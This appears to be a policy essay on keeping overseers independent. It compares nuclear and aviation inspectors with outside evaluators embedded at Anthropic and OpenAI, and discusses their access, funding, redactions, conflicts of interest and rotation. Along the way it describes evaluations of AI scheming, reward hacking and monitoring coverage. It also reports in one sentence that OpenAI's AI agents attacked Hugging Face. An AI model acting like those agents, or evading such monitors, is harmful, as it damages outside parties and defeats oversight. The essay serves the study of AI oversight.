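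The latest extension was a response to the same staffing problem. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, Hanson (2025) supported a ten-year limit because compulsory moves made posts hard to fill and keep filled. The Commission's decision, recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025), also lets residents telework full time for up to three years at the end of a tour, so that they need not relocate at once. The Commission asked staff to assess later how the changes have affected recruitment and retention, but did not ask about their effect on objectivity.

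The NRC had also asked other agencies how they handle similar posts. The Department of Energy sets no limit on tour length, and most of its representatives stay at one facility for their whole careers. In 2022, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose ten residents are the closest match, dropped its guideline of three to five years. The NRC concluded that none of the agencies was concerned about objectivity, but their lack of concern is weak evidence that they have no problem. The comparison also weakens the case for longer tours as a way to reduce vacancies, because the Department of Energy still needs contractors to cover work it can't staff. However, several of the Safety Board's residents quit at the end of their tours because they did not want to move back to Washington.

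### Other ways to keep residents objective

The NRC uses other safeguards besides the limit. Its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism toward a plant. A resident who has quarrelled with a plant's managers for six years may judge the plant as badly as one who has become friends with them.

Every resident inspector must spend at least a week a year inspecting another plant. Her manager talks to her several times a week, watches her work at least once a year where practical, and assesses her objectivity in her annual appraisal. The manager also tours the plant and compares its condition with her reports. Managers must also consider whether she independently verifies what plant staff tell her, which the evaluator in the opening example had stopped doing.

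The week elsewhere is a small burden and may refresh an inspector's idea of what is normal, but it is easy to cancel. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, gives the NRC's measure of "objectivity through diverse experience" the worst of three ratings. Aird attributes the rating to a government shutdown in the last quarter and expects a recovery in 2026. Aird may be right, but the agency had just lengthened inspectors' tours, arguing that its other safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity.

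In guidance the NRC issued in 2024, one manual set a firm seven-year limit while another allowed exceptions, some for efficiency. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) found that this inconsistency could undermine public perceptions of the agency and contribute to an appearance of conflict of interest. It did not substantiate a related allegation, so the finding concerns only the appearance of independence. In response, the NRC made the guidance consistent by adopting the looser version, removing the firm limit from the first manual and keeping the exceptions in the second.

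### Southwest Airlines

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage in flight, and one person died. The FAA later required airlines to inspect older 737s regularly for cracks. On March 14, 2007, Southwest discovered that it had missed these inspections on 46 aircraft and told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector the next day.

The FAA inspector should have made sure that Southwest grounded the planes. Instead, he encouraged the airline to report the violation through a voluntary programme that would spare it any penalty (Scovel, 2008, *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines*). The planes made another 1,451 flights over eight days, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. When Southwest finally inspected them, it found cracks in five.

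The Southwest manager in charge of both the airline's compliance with such directives and its voluntary disclosures was a former FAA inspector who had moved from the agency to the airline in two weeks. He had reported to the principal inspector at the FAA, so the two men had built their relationship as colleagues. A limit on the principal inspector's years overseeing Southwest might have separated them, but so might a rule restricting his former subordinate's work at the airline.

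The FAA's internal safeguards were also weak. One person could accept a disclosure and close the case, and nobody had to review the decision. The FAA had already accepted several disclosures of similar violations without making sure Southwest had fixed the underlying cause.

There is little evidence that the same friendship caused the FAA to miss its own inspections at Southwest. The FAA had not reviewed the airline's system for complying with safety directives since 1999. But in 2005 the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, which Scovel later headed, found that FAA inspectors had failed to complete 26% of planned inspections under the national programme. Since so many inspections were missed elsewhere, poor management alone explains much of the gap at Southwest.

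In the FAA's first response, at a congressional hearing in April 2008, its head of aviation safety, Nicholas Sabatini, blamed Southwest and the principal inspector, according to Government Executive's *Officials blast FAA relationship with airlines* (2008). Scovel thought the weaknesses were nationwide and recommended that the FAA periodically rotate its supervisory inspectors.

The FAA refused, saying regular moves were impractical for families and too expensive. It estimated that moving people every three years would cost $12 million a year for principal inspectors, $27 million if managers moved too, and $129.3 million for all flight inspectors. Scovel had asked only for supervisory inspectors to rotate, so the largest figure did not apply to his proposal. On the same assumptions, rotating principal inspectors every five years would have cost about $7 million a year. Some rotations need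 not have required a move, since the FAA office that oversaw American Airlines was in Fort Worth, in the same metropolitan area as the Southwest office.

Rotation might also have removed the people who raised the alarm. Two inspectors in the Southwest office became whistleblowers, and one of them had expressed concern about the airline's compliance as early as 2003. He was still sceptical at the time of the disclosure, after dealing with Southwest for at least four years. Long contact with an airline evidently affects people differently, and a three-year limit for all inspectors would have moved him before the disclosure.

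The FAA adopted a two-year cooling-off rule in 2011, and Congress put a similar restriction into law in 2012. An airline may not use a former FAA inspector to represent it before the agency if she inspected that airline, or oversaw its inspection, in the previous two years. She can still take a job there immediately and advise her new colleagues. The 2012 law did not require rotation, but it did require an office to investigate safety complaints from FAA staff, an idea the agency had resisted in 2008.

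These restrictions did not end the FAA's difficulties with Southwest. AVweb's *DOT* describes a later review in which the Inspector General again criticised the oversight of the airline, this time over the records of 88 second-hand aircraft. The Inspector General called on the FAA to make sure that its designated airworthiness representatives, people outside the agency whom it authorises to certify aircraft, verify maintenance records rather than rely on an airline's summaries. A cooling-off period for former inspectors does not address how these representatives check records.

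### Pay, removal and handover

The FAA's inspectors took no money from Southwest, but a public salary alone does not stop an overseer from adopting an industry's outlook. In 2003 the FAA announced a Customer Service Initiative, which defined its customers as the people and companies that applied to it for certificates and other services. Scovel concluded that this had unintentionally harmed oversight.

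Nuclear plants pay for their inspectors' time, but the fee rule gives them no say in who comes. When a resident inspector spends a week at another plant, the NRC bills that plant instead. This differs from the factory audits, where auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for its own inspection. The important difference seems to be whether the company that pays can also choose or drop the inspector.

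Companies may still have an informal way to get rid of an inspector. After one of the Southwest whistleblowers spoke up, someone made an anonymous complaint against him. The FAA office's manager said the principal inspector had indicated that it came from a Southwest representative. The complaint was vague and never substantiated, but the FAA took the whistleblower off oversight for five months. The principal inspector, who admitted letting the planes fly, merely moved to another FAA office. After Northwest Airlines complained, FAA managers gave a desk job to an inspector who had raised safety concerns.

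The NRC's written rules for handling complaints are more careful. Senior managers must ask plants for feedback about inspectors, which gives plants a regular chance to complain about strict ones, but the managers must also check that a criticism is valid before they act on it. A sensible addition would be to have a suspended inspector's replacement continue her open inquiries, so that a complaint can't stop them.

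Handover between inspectors has received less attention than their removal. The NRC's best protection is trying to keep at least two resident inspectors at each operating site, so one can remain when the other leaves. It also maintains a pool of trainees and normally expects a tour to last at least four years. *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2024) requires regional offices to record how long each post lacks a permanent inspector and how many temporary staff cover the gap.

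These arrangements work only if there are enough trained people. In the 1990s the NRC often sent trainees to plants within six months of hiring them, and they finished qualifying while serving as residents. They had to learn the profession and the plant at the same time, often without much help from a predecessor. In 2025 seven resident offices still fell below 90% of their intended staffing.

A handover should also cover the work the departing inspector did not do. When Southwest disclosed its violation, FAA inspectors had left 21 key inspections undone for at least five years. Anyone could see this from the FAA's own records without long experience of the airline, and a new principal inspector with no friends at Southwest could have started on the missed inspections in his first week. After the scandal, the FAA agreed to alert its regional managers to missed inspections every quarter.

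## What AI developers and their evaluators do now

The outsiders who now work inside AI developers are there by agreement, without the legal authority that bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have. The developer decides how much they see, and its own staff still decide whether to release a model.

### Safety decision roles

OpenAI created a preparedness team in October 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. The team's first head, Aleksander Madry, moved to other work at the company in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who led preparedness afterwards, moved to recruiting in 2025, and OpenAI was advertising for a new head that December.

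Nobody has held this post long enough to grow too comfortable in it. The post is only about three years old, so a five-year limit could not yet have removed anyone. Because it changes hands so often, keeping people longer would probably help more than limiting their terms, as in the theory section's worked example, where very short terms did the most damage.

A person can be new to a post without being new to the company. In October 2024, Jared Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish as Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out its safety policy. Both co-founded the company. In 2025, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, was leading the Google DeepMind council that recommends safety measures for very capable systems.

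A co-founder who takes such a post has no earlier verdicts of her own to defend, but she has old friends at the company, shares its outlook and probably owns a large stake in it. A tenure limit that counts only years in the post would treat her as a newcomer. Short tenure has been the more obvious problem at OpenAI, and long ties to the company look like the bigger one at the other two developers, though this judgment rests on a handful of careers.

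OpenAI also has overseers who are not its employees. The Safety and Security Committee of its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, governs safety and security practices across OpenAI. Zico Kolter chairs the committee, and its members sit on the Foundation's board. They are further from the engineers than a head of preparedness is, but the Foundation holds a large stake in the company, so its wealth depends on the business they oversee.

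### Why the outsiders came in

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and invited other developers to do the same. His statement, quoted by SE Gyges, cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on September 12.

Later that month Anthropic and other developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, and OpenAI followed with its first agreements on November 16. A company moving this fast is likely to start with organisations it already knows, as Anthropic did with METR, which is convenient but does not reduce familiarity.

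The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asked that developers neither own nor govern the organisations that evaluate them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings. It also asked each developer to admit several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. Admitting several organisations would help counter a shared outlook, since evaluators from different organisations are less likely to overlook the same thing.

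### METR at Anthropic

Six METR staff began work inside Anthropic in October 2026. The company gave them equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information from its reports but cannot veto the conclusions, as Boero (2026) also reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

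METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

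That table shows readers how much is missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of the missing material. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Familiarity could do the most harm here, because an evaluator who likes the company can choose the kinder interpretation without ignoring any facts. In Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's study, auditors leaned toward the company when they merely imagined that it had hired them. Nothing suggests that METR's staff did the same, but an outsider couldn't detect it from the published report.

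METR has publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator controlled by Anthropic could easily have avoided this dispute, since both sides agreed on the main question. This is a single case, though, and an evaluator unfamiliar with Anthropic might have judged the same evidence more harshly or more mildly.

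METR has already reviewed Anthropic several times. In 2025 it reviewed a pilot version of the company's risk report, relying partly on internal documents and interviews with key employees. It then sent its evaluator for the three-week trial in March 2026 and wrote the two reports published in November. After little more than a year, METR therefore has at least four earlier pieces of work to stay consistent with. An audit firm issuing annual opinions would need about four years to accumulate as many.

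METR has gained some formal protection over the same period. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies then approved which non-public information it could disclose. Its November reports describe every redaction that mattered to the conclusions. If METR keeps doing this, a later evaluator can at least see which earlier judgments rest on hidden evidence and should be checked first.

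### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations on November 16, 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit, studies how models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The fourth is METR, which now works with both rivals at once.

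Apollo Research has the longest fixed-term posting. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during OpenAI's internal use of its models, and whether the reasoning behind it could be detected.

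Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, to review the tests OpenAI uses to catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). They can look at earlier test runs and the written reasoning of a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally.

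METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring, of the kind METR carried out at Anthropic.

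Goodfire's role is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety during training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be useful, but Goodfire would face a self-review threat if it later judged the safety of a training run it had helped to fix.

The terms that matter most for independence look like this:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
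|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, with a larger follow-up planned for early 2027 |
| Money | METR takes no funding from AI companies | Apollo generally charges a market rate | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| What the developer can remove | Sensitive information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
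| What the evaluator can say about removals | That they happened, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

OpenAI must also review and approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. This screening is sensible, since the staff will see valuable secrets. But approval also lets a developer quietly keep out someone with a reputation for being difficult, a power that a nuclear plant does not have over its resident inspector.

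Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If its staff found a serious fault in one of these models and could not reproduce it in a released one, the public report would leave it out. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. This gives the evaluators readers who don't work alongside the engineers, and it makes the committee's own independence more important.

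Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessments include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, which criminals could exploit. But when a finding is about how the company makes decisions, a delay mostly protects the company, and it gives the company and its assessors more time to negotiate the wording.

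### Talking to employees

Rules about conversation affect familiarity more directly than rules about documents. Apollo can speak to some employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If any other employee approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

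Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The limited access worries her because employees are the people who tell evaluators what they are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the approved list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

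These limits may well reduce personal ties. An evaluator who sees only approved colleagues in scheduled meetings makes fewer friends than one who has lunch with the team. But the developer also chooses who explains its systems to her, and those people may all think a certain risk is theoretical. She could then adopt their view without getting to know them personally. In DeAngelo's terms, she may be more likely to report the problems she finds, but she may also find fewer.

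Mowshowitz reports that Apollo also cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation, or logs showing the gap, before publishing this. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions.

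The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and may improve accuracy. It also makes records far more valuable than trust. A long-serving evaluator would gain less from her friendships with engineers who confide in her, because she would still need the logs.

### Short stays and the hope of another one

Mowshowitz and Transluce say OpenAI's programme falls short of employee-like access. Mowshowitz is glad it exists and considers the four organisations good choices, but sees it as a retreat from Altman's promise in September. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible because those commitments were weaker than Altman's promise.

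A six-week stay makes friendship less likely, but it leaves very little time to learn how a large company tests its models. The supervisor at the New York Fed saw "the capture set in" within three weeks, which suggests that even a short stay may not prevent an evaluator from adopting the group's outlook. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. This would give evaluators time to learn the systems, but the longer contact is also why they would need the rotation that the same paper proposes.

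An evaluator's staff may be posted to a developer only briefly, even when the two organizations have a long relationship. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early models since GPT-4 and lists METR's measurements among the tests of GPT-5. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on training intended to prevent scheming and on how models' awareness of being tested affects their behavior. If that training turned out to have a flaw, Apollo would have to consider whether its own earlier work had missed it. A different Apollo employee could look at the problem afresh, but she would still have Apollo's reputation to protect, as in Corona and Randhawa's model of an audit firm.

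Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six weeks with a more complete assessment in early 2027, on terms they have not yet settled. The prospect of further work acts rather like the future fees in DeAngelo's theory, though no money changes hands. An evaluator that wants to be invited back could lose that chance by writing a harsh report. If it has access to only two developers, offending one puts half its relationships at risk.

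For a nonprofit evaluator, reputation may matter more than access to any one company. Transluce has promised to report publicly what access it requested and what OpenAI approved or refused, so readers could at least see if OpenAI withdrew access after a critical report. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) draws on auditing practice in other industries and warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

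OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". What such a period achieves depends on whether assessors must wait before joining OpenAI, which addresses their hope of a job there, or former staff must wait before assessing it, which addresses old ties. In describing its terms, Transluce mentions screening for conflicts but no waiting period of either kind.

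### The evaluators' own rules

METR, Apollo and Transluce all try to protect their independence, but they take different approaches to funding. METR is funded by donations and refuses any that employees of leading AI developers make or direct, but it does use a significant amount of free access to those developers' models.

Apollo Research generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a fair market rate, because it thinks evaluation should grow into an industry like other established ones. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out pay that depends on the outcome, as well as grants or investments from companies Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. Apollo also removes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from the evaluation of that developer. This is close to how auditing works and has the same main weakness, which is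 that the company being evaluated pays the evaluator. In the study of factory audits, who paid mattered about twice as much as whether an auditor had been there before.

The closest thing to a common rulebook is AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, so it is applying a standard it helped create. American accountants also wrote their own first rules on partner rotation, and Congress tightened those rules after Enron.

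| | Payment by the developer | Ties of individual staff | Future jobs at the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None, but free use of models | Mitigates conflicts or discloses them | Disclosed one evaluator's job talks |
| Apollo | Market rate, never dependent on the result | Removes anyone with a financial interest | Absent from its published summary |
| Transluce | None for the OpenAI pilot | OpenAI screens them for conflicts | Absent from its summary of the pilot's terms |
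| AEF-1 | No financial control by the developer | Asks about simultaneous employment | No specific question |

### What AEF-1 asks

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. The checklist asks whether anyone working on an evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, just finished consulting for it, or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no.

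In METR's October assessment of Anthropic, the checklist entry for simultaneous employment read "No", although one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The entry was correct, and METR disclosed the talks separately, which is how Bak-Coleman knew about them.

A job offer deserves more attention than a past job, because the patent examiners and credit analysts described earlier were lenient towards organisations they later joined. Disclosure lets readers discount the report, but they can't tell how much to discount it. It also doesn't change the evaluator's incentives, since she still wants the job. METR could have taken her off the assessment, but a small team would then have lost a member in the middle of the work.

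METR's disclosure also shows that there is a safeguard besides the checklist. AEF-1 separately requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest relevant to their evaluation, and talks about a job seem to qualify. Bak-Coleman's criticism is therefore strongest as a point about how people fill in forms. An evaluator has to recognise her own conflict to comply with a general duty, but not to answer a specific question. Bowlin and colleagues' experiments on prompts give some reason to think that the wording of a question can make a real difference.

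Disclosure rules in other fields cover past interests as well as current ones. Bak-Coleman points to the scientific journal *PNAS*, which counts competing interests from the 48 months before a paper's submission. Bak-Coleman also objects to the length of AEF-1, which runs to about 19 pages and cites hardly anything outside AI, while the committee of medical journal editors uses about one page. AEF-1's lack of a question about past interests matters more than its length, and adding one would take a single line.

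AEF-1 says that the developer under evaluation must not control the evaluator, but it does not expressly forbid control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not bar the work on that ground alone. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An evaluator partly owned by a competitor might be too harsh, which is the opposite of the risk from familiarity.

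When two American professional bodies for heart specialists write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to a company that makes a competing product may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An AI evaluation team could similarly let a member with a conflict of interest explain how a system works and leave the verdict to others. That member would still influence the people who decide, so the rule would limit the effect of the conflict without removing it.

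### Friends, landlords and authority

SE Gyges objects to METR's position at Anthropic partly because of the social ties and shared offices that METR disclosed, a concern that no checklist question would settle. An accountant would generally have a conflict of interest if she had lived with or dated the people whose accounts she was checking. Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem.

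Gyges's other two objections, made in September, a month before Anthropic announced its arrangement, are that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Six people with company equipment partly address the staffing objection. The objection about authority still stands, because Anthropic invited METR and can presumably end the invitation. A bank cannot send its examiners away, so Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors does not hold on this point.

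METR responds to the objection about social ties by disclosing them and pointing to the public disagreement over the warning threshold. The friendships remain, but few people can search a training run for signs of deception, and many of them know each other from earlier jobs or shared offices. A rule as strict as the accountants' would therefore exclude some of the most capable evaluators along with the most conflicted ones.

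### People who change sides

Several people have moved between developers and the organisations that judge them. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI and joined METR, whose *Frontier Risk Report* credits him for work on evaluations and infrastructure. That report covered OpenAI, and its AEF-1 checklist did not mention Cunningham's previous job, according to Bak-Coleman. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on how GPT-4o and other models handle mental health.

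Each of them brought knowledge that an outsider would have needed months to acquire. Hewitt also came close to reviewing a product he had worked on, although persuasion and mental health are different subjects. Both moves created an opportunity for bias, but neither shows that any occurred. To test for bias, a researcher would have to compare what an evaluator reports about a former or future employer with what she reports about other developers, as Cornaggia and colleagues did with credit ratings. Far too few assessments have been published to do that yet.

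A developer can also take on an outside organisation's staff by buying the organisation. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Cooling-off rules for individuals don't cover such a purchase, since the staff would join the developer without applying for jobs. Goodfire's refusal suggests that it was not working towards a sale, but its owners now know roughly how much OpenAI's goodwill might be worth to them.

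Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began as a team. He then evaluated advanced models for the US government at what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he is still a senior technical adviser. The OpenAI Foundation has now appointed him to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee, and he will attend the OpenAI company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

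To deal with the overlap, Christiano will recuse himself in his government job from everything related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. Recusing himself only from evaluations of OpenAI's models would have left a conflict, because a harsh government report on a rival's model could help OpenAI. The recusal also keeps one of the government's most experienced people from the work he knows best.

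The recusal covers only his government work. On the committee, he will oversee a company where he once ran a research team. Its models draw on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method he helped develop. He left about five years ago, and many of his colleagues from that time have probably left too. The Foundation describes him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. He will also be one of the few people to receive Transluce's full findings, including any about models that the public report may not discuss.

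## Applying the measures to AI developers, and their cost in expertise

METR's six staff at Anthropic are there under a pledge of ongoing access, so someone will have to decide how long each of them stays and where she goes next. She could move to a different model, a different team at Anthropic, or another developer:

| Where the evaluator goes | What she gets away from | What stays with her |
|---|---|---|
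| Another model at the same developer | Her verdicts on the old model | The same colleagues, outlook and monitoring systems |
| Another team at the same developer | Daily contact with the people she judged | The company's outlook, and friends down the corridor |
| Another developer | Old colleagues, their outlook and her old verdicts | General skill, and the first developer's secrets |

Moving evaluators between models loses the least expertise and probably does the least to reduce familiarity. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, a risk may depend on whether a company's monitors cover every place where its models run. An evaluator who approved those monitors last year still has a reason to defend that judgment when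 she reviews the next model.

Moving evaluators to a different developer helps the most. The closest evidence comes from the factory audits, where auditors who were new to a site and auditors with more general experience both reported more violations. An experienced evaluator at a developer she doesn't know would have both advantages. Apollo Research adds the economic argument that outside organisations can pool specialists in detecting scheming and spread them across several companies, because developers don't need that expertise to build their products. This works only if outside assessments become normal, rather than a one-off arrangement with a single willing developer.

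But factory auditors had much less to learn at each site than an outsider would at an AI developer. They answered yes-or-no questions about things like emergency lighting. Apollo concedes that AI developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider can feasibly learn.

Rotating evaluators between AI developers also risks carrying commercially sensitive knowledge to a competitor, whereas it does no harm if a factory auditor remembers where the last factory kept its fire extinguishers. Anthropic removed most of METR's key evidence from a public report because it could help rivals move faster. An evaluator who read that evidence and started at OpenAI a month later would still know which lines of research had turned out to be worth pursuing, even if a confidentiality agreement forbade her to tell anyone.

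A gap between postings would help. METR has assessed the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models without the companies' involvement, and an evaluator could spend six months on similar work between postings at Anthropic and OpenAI. She would stay in practice while the secrets she learned in her first posting became dated, and she would judge some models whose makers she had never met, much as a nuclear inspector spends a week at another plant.

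A team of six with three-year terms can replace one person every six months, so that five colleagues who know the company are there to help each newcomer. If all six arrived and left together, the team would lose the same amount of work on average, but all within the same few months, when it might have to assess an especially dangerous model. Nobody would be left to explain why the previous team had stopped running a certain test.

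Even if individuals rotate, METR as an organisation remains familiar with the developers it assesses. Its list of assessments includes at least nine that cover OpenAI models, beginning with GPT-4 in March 2023. Few organisations could replace METR, but a developer that uses several evaluators could instead swap what they assess every few years, so that a second organisation takes over assessing the monitoring systems while METR moves to something else. Anthropic already works with SecureBio and Accenture as well as METR, and is in early talks with others, though a swap only makes sense between organisations with the right skills.

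### A second look at old cases

A newcomer's fresh perspective may not last long. Florida restaurant inspectors reported noticeably fewer violations by their second visit to the same restaurant. A new evaluator should therefore start by reviewing old cases, before she learns which oddities her colleagues ignore.

Suppose the departing evaluator dismissed 200 unusual test results as harmless. Her successor picks 20 of them at random, reads the original logs without seeing the old verdicts, and judges each one herself. If 20 of the 200 were real faults, the sample has an 89% chance of including at least one. If the successor would recognise only half of such faults, she still has about a two-in-three chance of finding one. The exercise might take a few weeks. It would also give managers an estimate of how often the old evaluator was wrong, though only a rough one because the sample is small.

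She has to draw the sample from a complete list. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a hostile commentary on a METR job advert, describes METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On its first two site visits, METR used 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion, and it received the full set only on the third visit. Such a search is a sensible way to start an investigation but a poor way to find out what people have missed, because it finds only the kinds of trouble that someone already thought to look for.

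Some disagreements will be the newcomer's mistakes, since a result that looks alarming in the logs may have an innocent cause that veterans know. A third person should settle the disagreements while the departing evaluator is still available to explain her reasons. Shadowing should come afterwards, because a newcomer who starts by shadowing hears the innocent explanations before she has had a chance to doubt them.

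Good records make rotation much easier, because a successor who can rerun an old test doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory of it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of Anthropic's arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

### Borrowing staff from government institutes

A developer could also take evaluators on secondment from a government institute that tests advanced models, most obviously the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

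Neither institute is publicly known to have placed its own staff inside a developer, although a short or confidential posting could have gone unnoticed. AISI tests models before their release. CAISI's newer agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover some research as well as testing before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

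Secondment mainly remedies a shared outlook. A secondee brings another organisation's idea of what counts as serious, and sometimes knowledge that neither the developer nor a nonprofit has. In *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, a job advert for a new team, AISI promises to draw on expertise found only within government, especially in the national security community. Someone who has spent years studying how hostile states steal secrets may find a developer's safeguards less reassuring than its engineers do.

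AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, so it has people to lend. But many of its people already know the developers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI as staffed by alumni of OpenAI and Google, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. A former OpenAI employee seconded to OpenAI might already have friends there. AISI could avoid this by sending her to a different developer.

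CAISI's resources look more stretched. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, told lawmakers the center would benefit from more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to establish the center in law, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million a year.

Pay is an obstacle for both, because a secondee on a civil servant's salary would work beside people who earn far more. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with attracting top technical people despite paying less than the private sector. METR's pay is a rough guide to the market rate. Its *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs, and the advert that Ottenheimer discusses offered between $402,048 and $578,583.

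The law makes it easier to bring outside experts into government than to send government staff to a developer. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists federal hiring and guest researcher arrangements among the ways to join CAISI's work. Congress wrote the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the main law for lending out federal staff, with state governments and universities in mind, and it doesn't cover ordinary companies. To send an employee to a developer, CAISI would probably need a special agreement under which she stayed on its payroll and did her CAISI job at the developer's offices, as bank examiners do at banks.

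For AISI, the harder problem is political. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the White House wants American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tests them, because the companies are American. An administration that objects to British officials testing a finished model first is unlikely to welcome British officials working inside the company while it trains the next model. Google DeepMind's London offices might be an easier place to begin, though its parent company is American too.

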